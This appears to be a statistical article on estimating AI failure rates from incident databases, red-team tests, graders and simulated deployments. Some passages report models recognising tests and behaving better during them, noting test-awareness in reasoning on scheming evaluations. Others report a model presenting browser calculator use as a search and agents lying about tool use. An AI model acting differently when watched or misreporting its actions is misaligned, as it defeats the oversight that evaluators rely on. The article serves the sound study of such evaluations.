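|---|---|---|
| California vehicle rules | Companies testing driverless cars report collisions within ten days, and their miles once a year | In force |
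| California SB-53 | Developers of the most advanced models report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" report serious incidents | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers report serious incidents | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models report much the same events as in California | From January 2027 |
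| China's generative AI rules | Service providers report illegal content | In force |

*The National Law Review* reported the EU delay in July 2026. Wei and Heim also list South Korea among the places with a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. A US federal order requires crash reports for automated vehicles.

California's vehicle rules are the most useful for estimating rates because they cover both failures and exposure. SB-53 and the EU Act don't require regulators to publish the reports they receive. SB-53 also covers only a handful of developers and very severe events, so it may produce few reports even if it works well. Analysts outside government still rely on news coverage for data on most kinds of AI failure.

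### Exposure

A raw count of incidents can rise even if the risk per use stays the same. OECD (2026) partly corrected for this by dividing the count by the volume of AI news, and found that reported incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events. This correction allows for growing media interest in AI, but the number of news stories about a system is a poor measure of how many people use it.

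Abraham and colleagues took 75 driverless-car incidents, with 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database, covering the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. There were no incidents in 73 of the months (57%), and no month had more than four. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Their fitted delay distribution has a median of only about 17 days, so the average is high because some reports came very late. The most recent months in such a record will therefore look safer than they were. For driverless cars, California's records offer a better check.

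The researchers then tried to tell from the monthly counts whether the problem was growing, stable or under control. Their rule assigned each month to a phase according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. They applied the same rule to California's mandatory collision reports and compared the labels over 85 months. The labels agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

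(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This figure describes monthly labels, so it doesn't mean that the database missed 94% of collisions. It is also low partly because the database is sparse. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents but California had at least one collision, so the labels could not agree. In the other 39 months, they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two sources also differ in scope, since the database includes incidents outside California and some involving driver-assistance systems.

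Still, the monthly counts were barely correlated, at 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised this only to 0.20. The two series diverged most clearly after October 2023, when Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to almost none, from six to eight a month, but the database series was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this to a surge in news coverage.

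California's mileage data cover 48 of the months. In those months, the database has 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over the period while the raw count stayed flat, which suggests that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents. This evidence is weak because the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27) and the count, unlike the mileage, includes incidents from outside California.

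Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the data instead of relying on an automatic rule. By reading the incident reports, they identified Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in risk. But they did this in hindsight for an industry whose history is well known, so their analysis doesn't show that experts could recognise such changes as they happen.

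### Estimating harm and use separately

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, which shares several authors with the driverless-car study, compares the growth of total harm with the growth of total exposure instead of estimating a rate from incident counts alone. The analyst estimates both totals in each of two periods. A constant reporting bias cancels out when measuring growth. If one harm in ten becomes public in both years, each year's count is far too low, but the growth between them is correct.

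The main example concerns conversations in which US users talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. There were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, according to estimates based on user numbers and figures from OpenAI. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in an estimated 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations. These harmful conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 while the total tripled, so harm per conversation fell by about 44%. A model that allowed for errors in the estimates gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of simulations, the trend could not be classified.

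The estimated 44% fall in harm per conversation depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies, so errors in the number of conversations largely cancel when they divide harm by exposure. The result therefore depends mainly on the share of bad replies, which they took from OpenAI's results on difficult conversations and applied to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. If other chatbots improved less than OpenAI's, the actual fall was smaller.

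The incident databases contributed very little to these estimates. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD monitor's results, the researchers had one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The framework uses such counts as a minimum for the true harm, and these were far too low to affect the result.

### Stability

The chatbot example also shows how quickly a system's failure rate can change. The researchers assumed that ChatGPT gave bad replies in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. An incident record from the first half of that year would have been a poor guide to the second half, even though the product kept the same name.

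Use of AI can change just as fast. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The database had 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month until February 2022, and 6.5 a month from March 2022, around when they say easy-to-use deepfake tools arrived. The average over the whole period is 2.9 a month, about ten times the rate in the first five years and less than half the later rate.

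Changes in how people collect incidents can produce similar shifts. The AI Incident Database added a cluster of incidents from Kosovo in mid-2026 because Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and searched back through the local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OECD monitor switched to its present method in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling older entries to match. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that some themes are growing as a share of coverage, some are shrinking, and others come and go. These trends may reflect what journalists find newsworthy as well as what AI systems do.

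### Independence

A single event can enter a database several times. The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate entry. On 4 December 2026, the monitor listed the same fall in bitcoin's price twice, under different titles. In the chatbot example, the first search of the monitor found 77 matches for 2025, which the researchers reduced to three individual cases.

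Editors at the AI Incident Database group reports into incidents and have to decide how much one incident should cover. One entry covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated system reportedly banned by mistake. Fake airport videos about a Kosovo politician, however, are split into two entries, one for videos of voters supporting the politician and one for videos of voters opposing the same politician. If an analyst treats each entry as one trial, the two sets of videos together count twice as much as all the Discord bans.

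Grouping the reports into incidents helps. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly count should be about equal to its mean. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was more than 12 times the mean when they counted reports, but only 1.2 times when they counted incidents. With a ratio of 12, the 565 reports give about as much information on the rate as 47 independent events. A confidence interval that treated all 565 as independent would be far too narrow.

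Grouping can't remove the dependence between separate incidents with a common cause. Suppose the insurer's twenty losses came from ten software faults, each of which cost two customers about the same amount. The record would contain only ten independent losses. The chance that a loss from a new fault exceeds the observed maximum would be 1/11 instead of 1/21, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 13.9% to 25.9%. The insurer could correct for this by counting faults instead of incidents, but news reports about AI failures rarely identify the underlying fault.

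### Severity

To find the observed maximum, an analyst needs to know how severe each incident was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project in which a language model rates incidents from the AI Incident Database on ten kinds of harm. As a check, two human experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only fair, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. Several models agreed with the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an earlier version that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's.

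Errors of this kind tend to inflate the number of severe incidents, because there are many more mild incidents to misrate. Suppose a model sorts the insurer's twenty incidents into those above and below $1 million and gets 5% of each group wrong. On average, it will count 0.9 of the 18 smaller losses as large and 0.1 of the two large losses as small. The expected number of losses counted as large rises from 2 to 2.8, or by 40%.

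MIT also plans to reclassify the whole database with a different model and revised instructions, so the ratings and their observed maximum could change without any new incident.

A scale may also measure the wrong thing. The ratings in the driverless-car study came from a database field about national security. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe. The three rated substantial were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. No known fatal crash was rated above minor. The observed maximum is therefore a three-way tie that can't be used to estimate the chance of a fatal crash.

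### When small incidents go unreported

News coverage favours dramatic events, so a public record is more likely to miss small incidents. The effect on an estimate depends on whether the analyst wants the chance per incident or the rate per year. Suppose the insurer's customers report every loss above $1 million but only one in five of the smaller ones. The 18 smaller losses in the record then represent 90 real ones.

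| | Reported incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 2.5 years | 20 | 92 |
| Number per year | 8 | 36.8 |
| Share above $1 million | 10% | 2.2% |
| Losses above $1 million per year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the next one exceeds $2.4 million | 1/21 (4.8%) | 1/93 (1.1%) |
| Expected losses above $2.4 million per year | 0.38 | 0.40 |

If the insurer applied its 4.8% to every incident, it would overstate the chance that an incident exceeds the maximum by a factor of more than four. But the yearly rate of such incidents hardly changes, because counting the missing incidents lowers the chance per incident by about the same factor as it raises the number of incidents. In general, the expected yearly number of losses above the observed maximum is close to one divided by the length of the record in years (here 1/2.5, or 0.4), however many small losses the record contains.

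The figure of 1/21 is still correct for the next *reported* incident if reporting habits stay the same. But suppose customers begin to report two in five of the smaller losses. The insurer would then receive about 15 reports a year, and multiplying by 1/21 would give about 0.7 losses above $2.4 million a year, although the true rate is still about 0.4. The insurer could avoid this error by counting only losses above a threshold where it believes reporting is complete.

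The estimated yearly rate is also too low if some large incidents go unreported. If half do, the true rate is twice the estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six conditions that an incident must meet to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, and a record of it has to survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If an incident had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, given that it met the ones before, only 26% of incidents would enter the database.

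These conditions can favour a smaller harm over a larger one. A fatal robotaxi crash in the United States is very likely to appear in the databases, but a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes could do more financial damage in total and never appear, especially in a country where few news outlets publish in English. It is therefore reasonable to estimate a yearly rate from public records for sudden, visible disasters, but not for harm spread thinly over many people.

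### A check for drift

If AI incidents are becoming more severe, new maxima should occur more often than exchangeability predicts. To check this, an analyst can put the incidents in date order and count how many exceed all earlier ones. The first incident always counts as a maximum. The second has a 1/2 chance of exceeding the first, the third has a 1/3 chance of being the largest of three, and so on. Twenty exchangeable incidents should therefore set

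1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

maxima on average. The actual number varies a lot by chance.

| Maxima in 20 incidents | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 17.7% |
| 3 | 27.5% |
| 4 | 25.1% |
| 5 | 15.3% |
| 6 | 6.6% |
| 7 or more | 2.8% |

Six or more maxima occur in 9% of records with no drift, so an analyst who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm has to set the threshold at seven. This makes the test very weak. Suppose the chance that an incident's loss exceeds any given high level rises steadily and is ten times as high for the twentieth incident as for the first. In a simple model with independent losses, the expected number of maxima is then 4.8, compared with 3.6 without drift, and the test detects the change only 15% of the time.

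The test is weak because it counts only the incidents that set a new maximum, so it can miss a tendency for later incidents to be larger than earlier ones. A better test compares all 190 pairs of incidents and counts how often the later one is larger. It would detect the same growth about three times in four, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Counting maxima is still a useful quick check, but an unremarkable result is almost no evidence that the incidents are exchangeable.

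Public databases make even this check difficult. The analyst needs the dates of the events, because their order can differ greatly from the order in which editors added them. For example, one incident that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 is dated January 2020. The severity scale also needs enough levels, because incidents rated on a four-level scale can set at most four maxima, too few for the test to ever raise an alarm. And if the count of maxima is high, the analyst can't tell whether incidents became more severe or people stopped reporting the mild ones.

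### When use keeps growing

The insurer's figure of eight incidents a year assumes steady use. Suppose instead that its customers' use of AI agents doubles every year, while the risk per use stays the same. The twenty incidents are then concentrated towards the end of the record. The rate starts at about three a year and reaches about 17 a year after 2.5 years, although the average is still eight. The expected number of incidents in the next year is

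20 × (2^3.5 − 2^2.5) / (2^2.5 − 1) ≈ 24

which is three times the average that the insurer would get by dividing 20 by 2.5.

Each of these incidents still has a 1/21 chance of exceeding $2.4 million, so the expected number of such losses in the next year is about 1.2 instead of 0.38. The chance of at least one is 24/44, or 55%, compared with 29% for eight incidents. The insurer has an even chance of seeing a new maximum within about ten months instead of 2.5 years. Counting maxima would not detect this, because the count depends only on the order of the incidents, not on the time between them.

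An insurer that knows how many sessions its customers ran can calculate incidents per session and multiply by the number of sessions it expects next year. An analyst using a public database usually has to guess both how much use there was and how fast it is growing. If use in the example quadrupled every year instead of doubling, the same twenty incidents would imply about 62 in the next year instead of 24.

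## Do red-team and evaluation results meet the assumptions?

A test set, unlike a public incident database, has a known number of trials. But a confidence interval for a failure rate assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the queries the rate describes, and evaluators usually choose prompts rather than sampling them at random. Red teams try to make a system fail, so they pick requests that most users would never send.

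### Prompts chosen by the tester

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 queries to a chatbot is an attack, meaning an attempt to get harmful information out of it. The chatbot fails on 5% of attacks and on 1 in 100,000 ordinary queries. Its failure rate in deployment is then

0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.001% ≈ 0.006%

or 6 failures in 100,000 queries. A test set with a different mix gives a different rate, even if the chatbot behaves exactly as it does in deployment.

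| Test set | Expected failure rate | Compared with deployment |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 5% | 830 times too high |
| Half attacks, half ordinary queries | 2.5% | 420 times too high |
| All ordinary queries | 0.001% | 6 times too low |

To correct for the mix, the evaluator can multiply each group's failure rate by that group's share of real use and add the products. This is the same as weighting each test result by its group's share of real use divided by that group's share of the test. In the half-and-half test, each attack gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each ordinary query gets 0.999/0.5, or about 2.

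Weighting corrects the estimate but can leave a wide margin of error. Suppose 500 attacks produce 25 failures and 500 ordinary queries produce none. The weighted estimate is 0.005%, close to the true 0.006%. But by the rule of three, the failure rate on ordinary queries could be as high as 0.6%. Ordinary queries make up almost all real use, so the upper bound for deployment is about 100 times the true rate. The evaluator would need about 50,000 ordinary queries without a failure to lower the bound for that group to 0.006%.

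The evaluator also has to know how common attacks are. If they make up 1 in 100 queries, the failure rate in deployment is 0.051%, more than eight times the rate if they make up 1 in 1,000. Weighting can't correct for a kind of query that is missing from the test. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test queries and the deployment queries, because every failure could come from queries unlike those in the test.

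Kaur also compared two popular red-team sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the red-team prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary use, though they weren't designed to. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

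OpenAI can compare its test results with real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports results on a test set built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content on 21% of the relevant test prompts but in only 63 of every 100,000 answers to users, a rate about 330 times lower. For extremist content, the test rate was 0%, but the rate in real use was 4.6 per 100,000 answers.

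### Several outputs for each prompt

Evaluators often run each prompt several times. Suppose a test has 50 prompts with 20 outputs each, and none of the 1,000 outputs fails. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%. This bound is correct for the average failure rate on those 50 prompts, but too low for new prompts from the same source, because outputs from one prompt tend to pass or fail together.

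NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark and its generalized accuracy. To estimate the second, an evaluator has to allow for the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. The correlation is the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if the choice of prompt makes no difference and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. Anglin explains the standard correction, which comes from survey research and divides the number of outputs by the *design effect*:

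design effect = 1 + (outputs per prompt − 1) × correlation

With 20 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 1,000 outputs therefore count as about 95 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%.

Running each prompt more often would barely help. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of outputs from one prompt counts as two trials, so 50 prompts count as at most 100 trials. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would give the 0.3% bound with the same number of outputs.

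Measured correlations between repeated outputs are often large. *Who Gets Named (2026)*, which studies when language models name particular people, used 20 outputs per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt. Its 2,400 outputs were therefore equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each, and the correlations between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

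A test with no failures gives no information about the correlation between responses to the same prompt, because the results don't vary between or within prompts. The evaluator has to use a value from a similar test or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. In that case, each prompt counts as one trial, and the upper bound is 3/50, or 6%.

Combining the design effect with an exact binomial bound is also only approximate, because the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends modelling the differences between prompts directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each prompt has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For 50 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 1.7%. If some prompts fail about half the time and the rest never fail, the correlation is the same but the bound is 3.0%.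 The evaluator should therefore state which model the bound assumes.

### Outputs, prompts, campaigns and training runs

A bound on the share of prompts that draw a harmful response can be mistaken for a bound on the share of outputs that are harmful. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a harmful response for 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five outputs per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 outputs were harmful, so the published figures don't give the rate of harmful outputs that users would experience.

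The unit matters just as much when people compare systems. Suppose an attack works on 1% of independent attempts. A team that scores each attempt reports a 1% success rate, while a team that counts one or more successes in 100 attempts as a single success reports 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on mismatched comparisons of attack success rates.

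When an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, the prompts are not separate trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Ten independent, unsuccessful campaigns of 100 prompts each therefore count as ten trials, not 1,000, and give an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds.

A single unsuccessful campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is safe if the campaign would probably have succeeded against an unsafe one. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. An unsuccessful campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against safe models 85% of the time, because it provokes something trivial, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. A red team can estimate the success rate against unsafe models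 by running its campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often four models failed when each answered the same 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least deliberate randomness. Two of the models, Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS 20B, had almost equal safety scores (0.978 and 0.989) in an earlier test with three outputs per prompt. With 100 outputs per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's outputs failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's.

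Broadwater attributes the difference to the number of outputs, but apart from chance, three outputs per prompt give the same average failure rate as a hundred. The label counts from the longer test imply that Gemma should have scored about 0.88 in the short test and GPT-OSS about 0.92. The short test had about 270 outputs, too many for chance to explain such large differences between the expected and actual scores, so the two tests probably graded answers differently. The gap between the models also depends on the definition of failure. If only harmful outputs count, the failure rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Many of Gemma's other failures were answers that did not clearly refuse, and most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish.

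Repeated sampling is much better for finding which prompts fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three times in a row but only a 13% chance of passing 100 times in a row. If all 9,000 outputs of a model had been clean, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.03% for those 90 prompts and 3.3% for new prompts of the same kind. Broadwater therefore calculates intervals for the effect of temperature by resampling whole prompts, and describes the results as conditional on the prompts and settings tested.

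The trial can also be a whole training run. Companies often retrain a model on new data, and each run starts from different random numbers. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained models to detect made-up answers, with 59 runs for each of 36 combinations of model and amount of training data. A run failed if the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and made-up answers, was below 70%. One combination averaged 88%, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, and several of those did little better than guessing.

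Choi and colleagues propose a *recipe card* that lists how many runs the developer made, how many failed, and an upper bound on the failure probability. They found no failure probability in the documentation for the 300 published models they surveyed. For one model, BERT-base, none of the 59 runs failed, which gives an upper bound of 3.8% at 90% confidence or 5.0% at 95%. Showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail would take at least 459 runs.

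These bounds apply only to the training data used. When Choi and colleagues trained BERT-base with nearly the same settings on dialogues instead of question-and-answer pairs, 20 of 29 runs failed. A safety evaluation has the same limit if its result is meant to cover future versions of a model. A million clean outputs from one trained model count as only one clean training run, which gives an upper bound of 95% on the share of runs that fail, at 95% confidence.

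### Graders that miss failures

Large tests usually use another language model to grade the outputs. Suppose the grader catches 60% of failures and flags none of N outputs. The rule of three then puts an upper bound of 3/N on the rate of *detected* failures, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3/(0.6 × N), or 5/N.

If the 60% detection rate was estimated from a check in which the grader caught 12 of 20 failures that people had identified, the evaluator has to allow for error in that estimate. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally between the detection rate and the rate of detected failures gives a lower limit of 36% on the first and an upper limit of 3.7/N on the second. Dividing the upper limit by the lower limit gives a bound on the true failure rate of about 10/N, twice as high as if the detection rate were known to be 60%.

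When the grader does flag some outputs, a few of the flags may be false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and which amounts to

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader flags 3% of outputs, catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, the estimated failure rate is (3% − 2%)/(60% − 2%), or 1.7%. If the false-alarm rate is really 2.5%, the estimate falls to 0.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's error rates from outputs that people have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting for these errors becomes unstable when the grader flags failures barely more often than it flags good outputs. For rare failures,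 having people check every flagged output is safer, because it removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to correct for.

Missed failures can be a large problem in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of failure patterns. If the grader also caught only a fifth of individual failures, the upper bound of 3/N would become 15/N. The paper goes further and concludes that, without independent human data, a grader's count of zero can't put any upper bound on the true rate, because nobody knows whether the grader's earlier detection rate applies to the new batch.

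*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders that do well on ordinary outputs can lose accuracy when the model, the attack or the subject changes. In a data set where half of the outputs were harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, one grader was right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on another's. Human labels used to check a grader should therefore come from the same models and attacks as the test itself.

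### Stopping early and reusing a test

The interval also depends on why the test ended. Suppose a red team stops at its first failure, which comes on trial 100. The correct upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/99), or 3.0%, because the test shows only that the first 99 trials were clean. The 4.7% upper bound for one failure in 100 trials applies only if the team had planned to run 100 trials.

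The plain frequency, failures divided by trials, is too high on average when teams stop testing at their first failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, these teams' estimates average 4.7%, because the few teams that see a failure almost immediately report very high rates. A team can remove this bias by continuing until its second failure and dividing one by the number of trials *before* that failure.

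Rerunning the same test after fixing the failures creates a more serious error. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 300 prompts, and its developer trains it to fix those three. The model then passes all 300, and the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 1%. But if the training changed nothing else, the model's failure rate on new prompts is the same as before, and the first run's upper bound of 2.6% still applies. The developer needs new prompts to show that the training also reduced failures beyond those three.

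Even with fresh data, each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Choi and colleagues therefore require developers to fix the number of training runs in advance, count discarded runs, and split the allowed error across any planned attempts.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect tests may behave better during them than afterwards. In the worst case, it never fails when it detects a test, so only the undetected trials provide evidence about its later failure rate. If it detects 99% of 3,000 trials, 30 remain, and the upper bound on that rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

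Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests by showing it complete records of its own earlier work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often easy to recognise from their format, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question.

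A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour. They found such statements in 27% of records from tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own goals, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Most of the test records with such statements came from one group of tests, where the share was 44%. The share was below 15% in every other group and zero in several. The worst case above is therefore too pessimistic for most tests, but an evaluator can't tell by how much from clean results alone.

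### Simulating a deployment

Replaying real conversations can make a test more representative and harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. A grader counts the bad answers to forecast their rate after release. Once the model is in use, the same grader counts bad answers in real conversations to check the forecast.

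The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They revised these predictions after the model's release, when they had improved the simulation, but before they looked at the real rates. The predictions for earlier models were retrospective.

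OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were around a factor of ten, except for one of about 21. In that case, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

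The simulation's forecasts were better than those based on prompts chosen to be difficult. Among disallowed kinds of content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. But overall the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. It did better than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed most, but this comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the group.

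Simulation can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and if it contains none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 67,000. For rarer failures, OpenAI's researchers suggest importance sampling.

Williams and colleagues also set an upper limit on how often any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for could occur. They assumed that there were at most ten such kinds and that their automated audit would find any kind with at least ten examples in about 700,000 conversations. A kind that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would produce 20 examples on average and has a 0.5% chance of producing fewer than ten. For ten such kinds, the chance that at least one produces fewer than ten examples is at most 5%, which is the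 error they allowed. The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind, which supports a limit of 2.9 in 100,000 for each. If the audit needed only one example to find a kind, the limit would be about 0.8 in 100,000. The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found the calculator behaviour, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. The researchers had another language model imitate the agents' software tools, using the original records and copies of the files. A third model then tried to pick the real record from each pair and chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

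Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this approach on five models and 19 kinds of behaviour, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would usually have to do, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

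WildChat was much less useful for agents' behaviour, such as lying about tool use. Errors for those categories were about 37 times larger than for the others, probably because few people used chatbots as agents when the conversations took place. An auditor can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate common chatbot failures, but not the risk that an agent deletes a database.

### A guarantee that fails on new groups

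Replayed conversations can't include uses that begin only after a model's release. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured how such gaps affect a statistical guarantee. They studied systems that detect faulty machines by sound or identify AI-generated images. Each system decides only the cases that look safe enough and leaves the rest to a person. A rule based on the Clopper-Pearson bound sets the cut-off so that the error rate among the decided cases should exceed a chosen limit in at most 10% of repetitions.

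In a simulation with six groups of cases, the researchers first set the cut-off on one dataset that mixed all six groups and tested it on another that did the same. They then set it on three groups and tested it on the other three.

| Error budget | Over budget, groups mixed | Over budget, new groups | Over budget, new groups with a stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
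| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

The formula was the same each time, so the overruns in the third column occur because exchangeability fails. The bound is an average over the groups used to set it.

On real data, whether the system exceeded its budget depended largely on which groups were missing when the researchers set the cut-off. The image detector had to recognise pictures from seven AI generators, three of which were missing at that stage. With a budget of 20%, the system never went over if the missing generators included at most one of the three hardest to detect. It went over in 21% of repetitions when two of them were missing and in every repetition when all three were. For machine sounds, with a budget of 40%, nearly all the overruns occurred when valves were among the missing machines.

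The stricter cut-off in the table is the most cautious of the cut-offs calculated separately for each known group. It almost eliminated the overruns, but at a budget of 10% it reduced the share of cases the system decided from 62% to 2%. It also offers no guarantee for a new group harder than all the known ones.

A red team has the same problem with kinds of attack. Suppose it tries five kinds, with 1,000 prompts of each, and none works. The 5,000 failed prompts support a low bound on the success rate of those five kinds, in the proportions tested. For kinds not yet invented, they count as only five trials, one for each kind tested. Even if new kinds resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones, the upper bound on the share that would work is 45%.
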